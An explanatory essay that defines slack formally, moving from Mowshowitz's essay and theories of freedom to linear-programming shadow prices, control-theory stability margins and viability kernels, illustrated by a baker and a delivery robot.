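# Defining slack formally: spare resources and margin for error in bounded agents

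## What slack means and what a definition must capture

Slack is what an agent has left after meeting its constraints: spare time, spare money, open options, or room to make a mistake without serious consequences. Several fields use the word more narrowly. In project management, slack is the time by which a task can slip without delaying later tasks or the end of the project. In cloud computing, it is performance headroom. *Beyond the Limits* (2026), a paper on allocating machines in a data centre, describes a program's slack as the gap between its actual performance and a target, such as a maximum response time. No single formal definition covers all these uses. Optimisation, control theory, decision theory, queueing theory and population genetics each offer a candidate, but these candidates measure different things.

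Four words recur in all of them. An *agent* is anything that chooses between courses of action, including people, firms, animals and robots. Its *objective* ranks the outcomes it could bring about from worst to best. A *resource* is something the agent uses up or ties up in acting, such as money, fuel or hours. A *constraint* is a limit on what the agent can do or must achieve, and may come from physics, law, lack of money or an earlier promise. A *bounded agent* has limited resources, information and computing power. Slack matters mostly to bounded agents, because an agent that knew every future demand on it and could instantly work out a perfect plan would need much less slack.

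Suppose a baker has orders for fifty loaves, due at seven in the morning, and her objective is to fill them all. She starts at two, and her oven turns out a loaf every five minutes, so she can bake sixty by seven. She has dough for ninety, which will not keep until the next day. The simplest way to measure her slack is to subtract the loaves she needs from the loaves she can bake, which leaves ten loaves, or fifty minutes of oven time. Most of the difficulty in defining slack comes from cases where this kind of subtraction gives the wrong answer or none.

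### Mowshowitz's definition and its rivals

The broad use of "slack", for a condition of a whole life rather than a single schedule, comes from the essayist Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2017 defined it as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". He admitted that slack was hard to define and devoted much of the essay to its effects. People with slack have a margin for error. They can turn down a bad trade and wait for a better one, plan years ahead, or do the decent thing when it is against their interests. People without it tend to lose what little remains, because each forced choice leaves fewer options for the next.

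The simplest definition that readers proposed in response equates slack with spare resources. An agent's slack is the part of any limited resource, such as cash or goodwill, that it holds back to use when an opportunity comes. On this account, people end up without slack because they underestimate what a resource will be worth to them later, like a man who spends his savings at a casino some weeks before he loses his job. The definition is close to ordinary speech. The personal essay *on slack having room to be excited* likewise describes slack as spare capacity, but adds room to explore and robustness to small risks.

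Mowshowitz thought the idea that slack is spare resources was half right and raised two objections. First, an employee who must wear a suit and tie lacks slack that a colleague with no dress code has, but it is odd to call the missing thing a resource. Second, being able to get a resource can substitute for having it, so someone who can trade for what she needs may be comfortable without keeping a stock of it. One could broaden "resource" to cover dress codes and trading partners, but then the term would not explain much.

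Another reader proposed picturing the agent's possible actions as points on a plain, with the ground at each point raised to the height of the action's *utility*, a number for how good the result is by the agent's objective. On this view, slack is a broad plateau at the highest level, where the agent can stray some way from its intended action and still do well. If the highest ground is a sharp peak instead, a small slip makes the result much worse. A shorter version defines slack as the range over which a quantitative change in behaviour makes no qualitative change to the outcome. For the baker, that range is from two o'clock to ten to three, because she fills every order if she starts at any time in between.

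The essay *Defining Freedom* uses almost the same landscape to define freedom, a related idea. It treats constraints as cliffs in the utility function, and freedom as some measure of how many directions an agent can move in without a large loss of utility. For example, disobeying a tyrant who kills rebels is a high cliff, while choosing white socks that cost a dollar more is a dip.

The landscape definitions improve on the original in one respect, because the width of a plateau can be measured. But they capture only differences in height. For a prisoner in an empty cell, no action makes the day better or worse, so his landscape is perfectly flat, yet hardly anyone would say that he has slack. The shorter version also leaves open which changes in the outcome count as qualitative. If one burnt loaf counts, the baker has a narrower range than if only a missed order does.

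None of the rival definitions displaced Mowshowitz's original. In August 2020, the reference entry *Slack* on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning where the concept took hold, still opened with his words. A 2026 forum post, which condenses a 14,000-word philosophy article, argues that the definition never needed fixing and only looked faulty because of three puzzles: how a constraint can fail to bind, whether slack is just another name for freedom, and how there can be more or less of an absence.

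### How a constraint can fail to bind

A *binding constraint* is a limit that changes what the agent does or can achieve, so a limit that rules out only what the agent would never have chosen does not bind. Anatole France wrote ironically of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law takes an option away from everyone, but it has no effect on the rich man, who would have slept in his house anyway.

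A constraint can make an agent worse off without changing what the agent does. Suppose the baker delivers by the river road, and the council closes the hill road, which she has never used. Her route tomorrow will be the same as today's. But if the river road floods one day in ten, she now has no way through on those days, so the closure has already made her position worse. The 2026 post allows for such cases by reading "binds" in terms of probability, so a constraint can bind by making an action much less likely across the circumstances that may arise, even if nothing changes in what actually happens.

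Theorists of freedom also disagree about how much weight a merely possible constraint deserves. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman describe liberals as counting constraints that are more or less probable, whereas Christian List and Laura Valentini hold that the mere possibility of a constraint makes a person unfree. Carter and Shnayderman reject that view as untenable. Whichever view of freedom is right, slack seems to need the probabilistic one, because almost any misfortune is possible, and an agent that had to count each one at full weight would never have any slack.

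A second consequence is that if a constraint binds only when it blocks something the agent might want, an agent can gain slack by wanting less. Theorists of liberty are suspicious of this, since a prisoner who has trained himself not to want to leave is still in prison. But the idea has a long history. Carter and Huseynli (2026), in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty*, report that Isaiah Berlin, who gave the modern account of the two liberties, found a similar idea in St Ambrose, Epictetus and Kant, though the emphasis was more on the independence of the wise than on extinguishing desire.

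Measuring slack relative to an agent's wants is only partly satisfactory. A family content with a small flat has more to spare than a family on the same income that needs a large one. But if years of hardship have taught someone to ask for nothing, a definition that infers her wants from her behaviour will credit her with slack she does not have. The likeliest remedy is to include the wants she may come to have among the circumstances the definition considers, though this is probably hard to apply.

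### Slack and freedom

Without the word "binding", Mowshowitz's definition would be the textbook definition of negative liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. If someone locks a woman in a room, she loses some negative liberty even if she means to stay and never tries the door, but she loses slack only if there was a fair chance that she would need to get out.

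The same entry defines positive liberty as the possibility of acting so as to take control of one's life and realise one's fundamental purposes. Someone with an irresistible addiction lacks it, no matter how many options are open to them. Slack also differs from positive liberty, because a rich addict may have enough money to last for years and plenty of free time, yet have no control over how he uses them.

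The republican tradition supplies another account, which the philosopher Philip Pettit explains to Yascha Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. According to Pettit, the Romans held that having a master makes a person unfree. Their test case was a slave whose kind and gullible master lets him do nearly anything he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he is not free, because he needs his master's permission for everything he does. Pettit finds the same idea in the American colonies in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act and simultaneously declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

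Slack differs from republican freedom in the case of a slave with an indulgent master. The master could constrain the slave at any time, and on the probabilistic reading this power reduces the slave's slack in proportion to the chance that the master will use it. If the master were certain never to use it, the slave would lose no slack but would still lack republican freedom. Slack is therefore a poor guide to whether an arrangement is just, though it may still be a good guide to how much trouble someone can absorb next month.

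So far the comparison shows only where the concepts diverge. The 2026 post also offers a reason. A constraint can stop binding an agent in any of three ways:

- Someone removes the constraint.
- The agent gains resources that act as a buffer against it.
- The agent gains options that let it work around the constraint.

An agent can escape a constraint by removing it, holding a buffer against it, or working around it. The word "freedom" usually brings removal to mind. A house is a buffer, because the law against sleeping under bridges still applies to its owner, who never has to think about it. A marketable skill is a workaround, because it gives its holder other options. These categories overlap, since money buys options and options earn money, but slack covers all three.

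The post also says that freedom is mainly about limits that other people impose, whereas slack can disappear because of bad weather or a commitment the agent took on gladly. This contrast looks weaker, though it is a fair description of much philosophy. *Gruesome Freedom*, a critique of theories that equate freedom with non-interference, argues that they focus exclusively, or at least disproportionately, on constraints that come from other people's choices. But George Rainbolt's theory counts both human and natural constraints and treats freedom as a matter of degree, according to a description of his book at the bookseller momox books (2025). A review excerpted by Philosophy News says that, on his theory, people are unfree even to leap over tall buildings.

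If Rainbolt is right, slack and freedom can't be distinguished by the source of a constraint, but they can still be distinguished by whether the constraint binds. He counts being unable to leap over buildings as an unfreedom, though one that matters less than others, but this inability reduces almost nobody's slack because it rarely binds.

### How an absence can have degrees

If slack is an absence, it seems an agent should either have it or not, because absence doesn't come in degrees. A woman ten metres from her house is just as absent from home as a woman a kilometre from hers, even though the second is further away.

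The 2026 post explains slack by analogy to holes. A hole consists of nothing, but it has a size, which depends on the shape of the surrounding material and not on the amount. The same clay can enclose a wide hollow or a narrow one. Slack is similarly the space that constraints leave between them. An agent with very few constraints may have almost no slack because one of them is tight and everything else has to be arranged around it, while an agent with dozens of rules may have plenty because they barely restrict what it does.

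So adding resources does not always add slack. Twice as much dough would not let the baker accept another order, because the oven is her *bottleneck*, the limit she reaches first. Adding a constraint does not always reduce slack overall, either. One of Mowshowitz's readers described going without a driving licence in a city with good public transport, where the money saved on a car more than covers the occasional taxi.

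The analogy with a hole explains why slack can have degrees, but it does not provide a scale. A hole has a depth, a width and a volume, and a narrow shaft may be deeper than a crater but hold far less. Slack may well have several dimensions too. An agent with ten spare hours and no cash is better placed to handle a sudden illness, but worse placed to handle a broken boiler, than one with two spare hours and a month's pay in the bank. It may be impossible to say which has more slack without specifying the problem they face. In computing, *Beyond the Limits* assigns negative slack to a program that has already missed its target, which fits the analogy poorly because a hole cannot have a negative size.

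### Seven test cases

Given these arguments, a formal definition must handle seven cases correctly. We can illustrate them with the baker, who has orders for fifty loaves, oven time for sixty and dough for ninety.

1. **Slack comes in degrees.** With oven time for sixty-five loaves she has more slack than with time for sixty. A definition that returns only "some" or "none" is too coarse. It helps if the scale also runs below zero, for the morning when she has fifty orders and time for forty-five.

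2. **A ban on what the agent would never do costs it no slack.** If the town forbids bakers to sell fireworks, nothing changes for her. "Never" has to include the unusual days, however, or the definition will miss the closure of the hill road.

3. **More of a resource that is not the bottleneck adds none.** She can take ten late orders with dough for ninety loaves and ten with dough for two hundred.

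4. **Reserves and workarounds both count.** A neighbour who will bake ten loaves for her on request raises the number of late orders she can take from ten to twenty. A faster oven of her own would do the same. A measure that looks only at what she owns misses the neighbour.

5. **Lifting a constraint can reduce slack if rivals then compete harder.** Suppose the town drops a rule that no bakery may open before seven. Her rivals open at six, her customers expect their bread at six, and she now has time for forty-eight loaves against fifty orders. The mobile phone had a similar history: at first it let people leave the house while they waited for an important call, and later employers came to expect an answer at any hour. Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020), which credits Mowshowitz with the term, even uses "slack" to mean the total absence of competition. A general definition need not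 go that far, but it cannot treat the behaviour of others as fixed.

6. **Waste is not slack.** *Waste* is an unused resource that would improve no outcome in any circumstance the agent may meet. With her own oven and the neighbour's help the baker can turn out seventy loaves at most, so the dough for the last twenty is waste. The two are easy to confuse, because on an ordinary day both sit idle. *Beyond the Limits* describes the capacity that programs leave unused so that they can ride out sudden spikes in demand, and in the next sentence calls it waste that operators try to minimise without missing their targets.

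7. **A bounded agent can estimate its own slack.** The baker cannot list every morning she might face and work out the best response to each. She needs a rough figure from things she can observe, such as the clock and the order book, and she needs it before the fifty spare minutes have gone.

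## Setting up the problem and pricing a spare unit

We could calculate the baker's ten spare loaves by subtraction because the story gave us what she wanted, what she could run short of and when her morning ended. To measure slack in general, we first have to specify the agent's goal, its limited resources and the time period.

### What to write down

The list has six entries:

- the *states* the agent can be in, where a state includes every fact that affects what the agent can do and what will follow;
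- the *actions* open to it in each state;
- the constraints on those actions;
- the objective;
- the *disturbances*, meaning anything outside the agent's choice that pushes it towards a constraint;
- the *horizon*, the moment when the accounting stops.

*From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) compares how engineers and computer scientists describe problems where decisions alternate with new information, and lists five elements of such problems. It derives the constraints from the state, includes the horizon in the objective, and adds a *transition function*, a rule that determines the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance.

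The paper recommends writing down the whole model before choosing a way to solve it. It also criticises a habit in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, of giving only the probability of moving from one state to another, which hides the disturbance. This matters for slack because spare resources are useful mainly when a disturbance arrives. The paper also describes it as a mistake to equate the state with physical facts, such as the fuel in a tank. Prices, weather and the agent's beliefs belong in the state too. Two drivers with half a tank each are in different states if only one of them knows that the next petrol station is shut.

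The objective is easy to leave out, but without one no constraint can bind in the sense used here, because no action is better than any other. George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving the linear problems described below, set out in 1946–47 to mechanise the US air force's planning. Dantzig (1990) recalls that he started from a model of the national economy and had to add an objective to it.

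### The courier example

A delivery robot leaves its depot with 100 units of battery. A delivery normally uses 10 units, but with probability 0.1 it uses 15, perhaps because a lift is out of order. The amount each delivery uses is independent of the others. The trip back to the depot uses 10 units, and the robot can arrive with an empty battery. If the battery runs out before the robot gets back, the owner loses it, a loss equal to the value of 20 deliveries.

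The state is the charge remaining and the number of deliveries still to make. After each delivery the charge falls by 10, and by a further 5 if the delivery was a costly one. The horizon is a single outing, so leftover charge has no value afterwards. The objective is the expected score:

deliveries planned − 20 × probability of losing the robot.

For now, the robot fixes its number of deliveries before leaving the depot, although a robot that could turn back early would do better. All planned deliveries count as made, even if the robot never gets home. This rarely overstates the number made, because a robot that runs out of charge usually does so on the way back. With nine deliveries planned, it fails before completing the ninth on about 5% of outings, and with eight planned, it fails before completing the eighth on about 0.04%. But the rule makes sense only for plans that the robot could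 complete on a good day, which means nine deliveries at most, because otherwise it would reward planning deliveries that the robot could not make.

### Slack variables and shadow prices

Suppose first that every delivery costs exactly 10 units. The problem is then a *linear program*: the objective and the constraints just add up quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. As *Stochastic Optimization with Parametric Cost Function Approximations* (2017) points out, sequences of decisions under uncertainty need a richer notation. But the simple version already gives "slack" an exact meaning. If x is the number of deliveries, the battery constraint is

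10x + 10 ≤ 100.

A *slack variable*, s, takes up the difference and turns the inequality into an equation:

10x + 10 + s = 100, with s ≥ 0.

Slack is the amount of a resource available minus the amount used. O'Reilly's *Slack and Surplus* gives the example of a furniture maker with 240 hours of carpentry time, where a table takes four hours and a chair takes three. Making 20 tables and 25 chairs uses 155 hours and leaves 85. The best plan, 30 tables and 40 chairs, leaves none. So slack in this sense is a property of the plan rather than the workshop.

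The robot's best plan is nine deliveries, with s = 0. The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best achievable result improves when the constraint loosens by one unit. Ten more units of battery would allow one more delivery, so the shadow price of battery is 0.1 deliveries per unit. Van Roy and Mason show in *Duality* that a firm's resources, valued at their shadow prices, add up to its best possible profit. The same holds for the robot, since the 90 units left after setting aside the trip home are worth 90 × 0.1 = 9 deliveries.

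Van Roy and Mason also describe a shadow price as the most one should pay for another unit. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* objects that this can lead to wrong decisions, because the shadow price already accounts for any running costs in the objective. The robot's objective leaves out electricity, so 0.1 delivery is the most its owner should pay in total for a unit of charge, including electricity. If she had already deducted electricity from the value of each delivery, the shadow price would be the most she should pay on top of the normal tariff.

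Fractions are also a problem, because one extra unit of battery powers only a tenth of a delivery, which is useless. AIMMS's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter on interpreting the output of optimisation software, warns that such prices have very limited application when the answer must be a whole number.

### Complementary slackness

Now suppose only seven customers want a delivery. Seven deliveries and the trip home use 80 units, so 20 are spare. Another unit of battery wouldn't add a delivery, so its shadow price is zero, while another customer would add one delivery.

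This pattern holds for every constraint in a linear program. At the best plan,

shadow price × slack = 0.

This is the rule of *complementary slackness*. If some of a resource is left over, its price is zero, and if its price is above zero, none of it is left over. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, prove the rule with matrices, but the robot needs only one line of algebra. Let u be the price of a unit of battery and v the price of a customer. Neither price can be negative, and together they must value what a delivery uses at no less than the delivery itself, so 10u + v ≥ 1. Then

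(90u + 7v) − x = u(90 − 10x) + v(7 − x) + x(10u + v − 1).

The left side is the value of everything the robot has, minus what it achieves. Each of the three terms on the right is the product of two nonnegative numbers. At the best plan and the correct prices, the left side is zero, by the same result that showed the 90 units were worth nine deliveries. So every term on the right must also be zero. The first term is the price of battery multiplied by the battery left over. With seven customers, x = 7, u = 0 and v = 1.

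Van Roy and Mason's main example is a factory that makes cars and trucks. At the most profitable output, metal stamping and engine assembly run at full capacity, and an extra percentage point of capacity is worth about $681,000 in stamping and $92,000 in engine assembly. More than half of the truck assembly line is idle, so its shadow price is zero. But if the firm expands engine assembly far enough, truck assembly becomes binding too. The prices hold only for changes small enough to leave the same constraints binding.

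### Why slack looks worthless

Complementary slackness gets two of the baker's test cases right, because it assigns a shadow price of zero to both a ban on selling fireworks and her extra dough. But it also creates a puzzle, because at a known optimum an extra unit of anything the agent has to spare is worth nothing. McCarl and Spreen accept this as ordinary economics, in which farmland has a price because it is limited and air has none.

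*Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point with a chemical reaction. Each mole of aspirin takes one mole of salicylic acid and one of acetic anhydride, so a chemist who has one mole of the first and two of the second cannot make more aspirin with a third mole of anhydride. The post concludes that an optimiser can ignore the slack constraints. An agent that took this literally would sell every spare hour and spend every spare pound, treating as waste the slack whose benefits Mowshowitz's essay describes.

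A zero price applies only to the next unit, and the units already in hand may be worth a good deal. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that for a large class of problems, including linear programs, a shadow price sets an upper limit on the gain from loosening a constraint but only a lower limit on the loss from tightening it. So a low price rules out a large gain but not a large loss. McCarl and Spreen give an example in which two products share a joint limit of 100 units and each has its own limit of 50. Raising the joint limit to 101 adds nothing to profit, while lowering it to 99 reduces profit by 2.

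However, this doesn't help the robot with seven customers. If its owner takes away all 20 spare units, it still makes seven deliveries and gets home. As long as the robot knows exactly how many units each delivery will use, all of its slack is worthless, not just the last unit.

### What uncertainty changes

We now restore the 0.1 chance that a delivery costs 15 units. If the robot plans n deliveries and K of them are costly, it uses 10 + 10n + 5K units and gets home if K is at most 18 − 2n. The chance of exactly k costly deliveries out of n is the number of ways to choose k from n, multiplied by 0.1 to the power k and 0.9 to the power n − k.

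With nine deliveries planned, the battery runs out if any delivery uses extra charge. The chance that none does is 0.9⁹, or 0.387, so the owner loses the robot with probability 0.613. With eight planned, the robot can handle two deliveries that use extra charge. The chances of none, one and two are 0.430, 0.383 and 0.149, which add up to 0.962 and leave a 0.038 chance of loss. With seven planned, the battery runs out only if five or more deliveries use extra charge, and the chance of that is about 0.0002.

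| Deliveries planned | Costly deliveries the robot can absorb | Chance of losing the robot | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.613 | −3.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.038 | 7.24 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0002 | 7.00 |

The nine-delivery plan, which was best under certainty, is now worse than leaving the robot in the depot. Dropping to eight gives up one delivery and avoids an expected loss of about 11.5 deliveries. Dropping to seven gives up another and avoids only about 0.76, so eight is best. Seven would be better only if losing the robot were as bad as losing more than about 26 deliveries. General rules for sizing a reserve use the same kind of comparison.

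With eight planned, an outing can end in any of these ways:

| Costly deliveries | Chance | Battery left | Gain from 5 more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.033 | −5 | 20 |
| 4 or more | 0.005 | −10 or lower | 0 |

On average the robot comes home with about 6 units unused (0.430 × 10 + 0.383 × 5 = 6.2, counting a shortfall as zero). But 5 more units would still raise the expected score by about 0.66 delivery (0.033 × 20), because they would keep the robot from running out when exactly three deliveries need extra energy. That is about 0.13 delivery per unit, more than a unit was worth when each delivery's energy use was known in advance and the robot used the whole battery.

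Complementary slackness still holds in every row of the table, because no row has both battery left over and a gain from having more. But the robot has to choose its plan before it knows which row it will be in, and the average leftover battery and the average gain from more battery are both positive across the rows. The puzzle arose from assuming that the agent already knows what will happen.

The 20 spare units that seemed worthless to the robot with seven customers are now worth about 1.3 deliveries, although it would use few of them on most outings. Without them it would have 80 units, and a plan of seven deliveries would fail more than half the time. Its best plan would be six deliveries, with an expected score of 5.68 instead of 7.00.

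These values change in jumps. One extra unit beyond 100 adds nothing, because the energy needed rises in steps of five. With one unit fewer, a robot planning eight deliveries could absorb only one high-energy delivery. Its best response would be to plan seven instead, which lowers the expected score by about 0.29. Any value given for spare battery therefore has to specify how many units are involved and whether they are added or removed.

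The probabilistic sense of "binds" in the 2026 post, *Another Look at Slack*, also helps an agent decide which shortage to fix first. An exercise in *Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises* uses a card game in which a player draws five cards and gets three units of energy each turn. Playing a card uses one unit, and energy cards give back two. In a 25-card deck with two energy cards, the player runs short of energy on 63% of turns and short of cards on 3%. With eight energy cards, the figures are 12% and 53%, so the shortage to fix first changes from energy to cards, though both remain possible.

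### Errors that give a wrong answer

A missing constraint makes slack look larger than it is. If the robot's designer forgets the trip home, nine deliveries seem to leave 10 units spare and room for a tenth delivery. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts how Dantzig applied linear programming to his own meals. In one version of the story, his program had no constraint for what a person can stomach, so the first solution had him drinking litres of vinegar a day. When he ruled out vinegar, the next solution was based on about 200 bouillon cubes.

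A planner can also know about a constraint and wrongly assume that it is slack. *Relaxation-Based Search* gives the example of someone planning a holiday who assumes the flight will be easy to arrange and goes to the airport on 22 December to ask what is available.

Spare amounts in different units can't be added, so a robot with 20 spare units of battery and 30 spare minutes doesn't have a total slack of 50. Even for a single resource, the number depends on the choice of unit. Measuring the same battery in units a tenth the size turns a slack of 20 into 200. Multiplying each spare amount by its value per unit converts them all into deliveries, but those values have to come from the uncertain problem, because the shadow price of every spare resource in the certain problem is zero.

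The last error is to use averages in place of distributions. The average delivery uses 10.5 units, so eight deliveries and the trip home use 94 units on average, and nine use 104.5. With a battery of 100, a planner using only averages will choose eight. That happens to be the right choice, though he will expect a score of 8 when the true expected score is 7.24. If the battery holds 105 units instead, nine deliveries fit on average, so he switches to nine. But the robot then gets home only if at most one delivery uses more energy than usual, and the owner loses it with probability 0.225. The expected score falls from 7.24 to 4.50, even though the battery is larger.

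## Measuring how much disturbance an agent can absorb

To price the robot's spare battery, we needed the probability of a costly delivery and a figure for the loss of the robot. Many agents have neither, but they can still ask how much could go wrong before they break a constraint. An agent's *margin* is the largest disturbance it can take without breaking one. If |d| is the size of a disturbance d, then

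margin = the largest r such that the agent meets every constraint whenever |d| ≤ r.

The robot can absorb 10 units of extra consumption if it plans eight deliveries, and none if it plans nine. These margins don't depend on how often costly deliveries happen.

The margin depends on which disturbances we consider and how we measure them. Suppose a headwind can also make the trip home use more charge. The robot planning eight deliveries can absorb two deliveries that use extra charge, or a trip home that uses 20 units instead of 10, but not both on the same outing. Testing for each problem separately will not reveal this. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that control engineers made this mistake in the 1970s when they designed systems with several feedback loops one loop at a time, despite a warning that a system should tolerate every combination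 of changes to its loops.

### Gain and phase margins

A feedback controller measures something, compares it with a target and makes a correction, as a person does when adjusting a shower. If the tap is more powerful than she thinks, her corrections overshoot. If the pipe is longer than she thinks, each correction takes effect late, and she keeps turning the tap in the meantime. A large enough error of either kind makes the temperature swing further above and below the target each time, which engineers call instability.

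The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the response can change before the system becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the system can have before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full swing. With a phase margin of 60 degrees, corrections could arrive up to a sixth of a swing later. In both cases the constraint is stability, and the disturbance is an error in the controller's model.

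Engineers can read both margins off a single curve. They break the loop at one point, send in a steady wave of frequency ω, and compare it with the wave that comes back. The result is a complex number, L(ω), whose size shows how much the loop amplified the wave and whose angle shows how far the loop shifted its timing. If L(ω) = −1, each correction comes back at full strength and at exactly the wrong moment, so the oscillation sustains itself. The distance from L(ω) to −1 is |1 + L(ω)|.

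The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the optimal controller for a system with linear equations whose whole state it can measure exactly. It minimises a running total of squared deviations from the target plus squared control effort. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* shows that for this controller |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency, whatever the system and whatever the weights in the cost. The margins then follow from geometry:

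- The curve can't enter a circle of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Multiplying the gain by k causes trouble only if L = −1/k somewhere, and that requires k to be one half or less. So the gain can rise without limit, or fall by nearly half.
- The phase margin concerns points where L has size 1. A point one unit from the origin and at least one unit from −1 must be at least 60 degrees round from −1, because the closest such point forms an equilateral triangle with −1 and the origin.

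According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved the gain result in a 1975 master's thesis, even for gains that vary simultaneously in several control channels. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the guarantee to a wide range of other changes in the system, including nonlinear, time-varying ones. The function the regulator minimises has no term for robustness, so these margins are a by-product of minimising it.

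### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Few real controllers can measure the full state, so the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller estimates it from partial, noisy measurements. Its Kalman filter predicts the state from a model, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and passes the estimate to the regulator. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, this controller minimizes the expected value of its quadratic objective. But in 1978 John Doyle gave a counterexample showing that it has no guaranteed margin.

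Doyle's system has a hidden quantity and a measured one, and each grows if left alone. The controller pushes the hidden quantity, which in turn drives the measured one. The designer can vary q, the weight that the cost puts on deviations, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances relative to the noise in the measurements. The optimal gains of the regulator and the filter are then proportional to

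f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the controller's push is really m times as strong as the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and the system becomes unstable if the push is more than 1% stronger than assumed. If q and σ are both 9,600, then f and d are both 100, and an error of just over 0.01% makes the system unstable. Even with q and σ close to zero, the system can't tolerate an error above 6.25%. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyzes a version in which the controller acts at fixed intervals. That system is stable only while the gain stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its assumed value, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

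The inequality shows how optimisation produces the fragility. The error in the model, m − 1, is multiplied by both gains. Raising q increases the penalty on deviations and raising σ makes the filter rely more on its measurements, so either change makes the optimal controller react more strongly. The cost is an average over the noise in the model and includes no penalty for the model being wrong. Minimising it will therefore sacrifice any amount of margin for even a tiny reduction in cost.

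The regulator is also optimal, yet it has wide margins, so optimisation alone doesn't explain the result. The difference is that the regulator measures the whole state, so the effect of a wrong model shows up directly in its measurements, whereas the LQG controller has to use the model to estimate what it can't measure. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) show that even the regulator has no uniform robustness guarantee when it acts at fixed intervals, as a digital controller does.

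Doyle's system is arguably artificial, and Lee and colleagues say as much about their own variant of it, but they add that systems which respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others are similarly sensitive. Practical warnings also preceded Doyle's proof. Safonov and Fan describe a design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) still include a warning that such a controller may work very well at the assumed gain but be unstable if the true gain is 10% higher or lower.

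A designer can recover some margin by pretending the system is noisier than it is. Lee and colleagues note that this sacrifices some performance on the stated objective once data are abundant. They also prove a lower limit on how far any controller learned from N recorded runs falls short of the optimum. In their variant of Doyle's system, the limit is proportional to 1/(N s^1.5), where s is both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. If s falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as much data to do equally well, though the optimal controller's score on the objective hardly changes.

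### States that leave a way out

Gain and phase margins describe a controller that stays close to a target. For agents in general, a more useful question is which states still leave them a way to meet their constraints. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his colleagues developed *viability theory* to answer it. Let K be the set of states in which the agent meets all its constraints. The *viability kernel* of K contains the states from which at least one course of action keeps the agent in K for good. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it as

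Viab(K) = {x in K : for some control u, φ(t, x, u) is in K for all t ≥ 0},

where φ(t, x, u) is the state that the agent reaches at time t if it starts at x and uses u. A car ten metres from a cliff edge at 100 kilometres an hour is still in K, because it is on the road. But it is outside the kernel, because it can't stop or turn in time.

A local test avoids the impossible task of checking every future one by one. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* defines a *viability domain* as a set in which every point has at least one available direction of motion that doesn't lead out of the set. An agent inside such a set can always stay in it, and the kernel is the largest closed viability domain within K.

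If disturbances can occur, the agent needs a course of action that works against every disturbance in some specified set. More states are safe when the agent has *recourse*, the ability to change its plan after seeing what has happened. It can then respond differently to each sequence of disturbances, rather than needing a single plan that works for all of them.

*Reachability analysis* finds the same kernel by working backward from the states that count as failure. To these it adds every state from which a disturbance could force failure at the next step, whatever the agent does. It then adds the states from which a disturbance could force the agent into this larger set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The result is the *backward reachable set*, and the kernel is everything outside it. The method can also record a *clearance* for each state, which is how close the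 agent comes to failure if it acts as well as possible against the worst possible disturbances.

Clearance does well on several of the baker's test cases. It comes in degrees and can be negative. It counts workarounds as well as reserves, because asking the neighbour for help is one of the baker's options. But clearance measures only the distance from failure, so a robot that never leaves the depot has more clearance than one that delivers all day.

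### The courier that can turn back

Suppose the robot can decide after each delivery whether to make another or go home. Its constraint is that it must not run out of charge before it gets home. The trip home uses 10 units, so between deliveries the kernel consists of every charge of at least 10 units. A robot with 9 units hasn't broken the constraint yet, but it will run out before it gets home whatever it does.

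A delivery uses at most 15 units, so the robot is certain to end one in the kernel only if it starts with at least 25. If the robot makes another delivery whenever it has at least 25 units left and otherwise goes home, the owner will never lose it.

We can work out how many deliveries it makes:

- It always makes six, because even five costly deliveries leave 25 units.
- It makes a seventh if no more than three of the first six were costly, which has probability 0.9987.
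- It makes an eighth if no more than one of the first seven was costly, which has probability 0.8503.
- It never makes a ninth, because eight deliveries leave at most 20 units.

The average is 6 + 0.9987 + 0.8503 = 7.85 deliveries. A riskier rule would score lower. With 20 units left, a ninth delivery would add 1 to the score but carry a 0.1 chance of losing the robot, which subtracts 20, so on average it would lower the score by 1.

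| Policy | Chance of losing the robot | Expected score | Average charge left on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six deliveries | 0 | 6.00 | 27.0 |
| Always eight deliveries | 0.038 | 7.24 | 6.2 |
| Turn back below 25 units | 0 | 7.85 | 7.6 |

The ability to turn back replaces part of the reserve. A fixed plan that never loses the robot has to allow 15 units for every delivery, so it stops at six deliveries and starts with 30 units in reserve, most of which go unused. A robot that can turn back has the same guarantee but needs to reserve only 5 units, for the next delivery. Being able to turn back raises the expected score by 0.61 over the best fixed plan, nearly as much as the 0.66 that five more units of battery would add.

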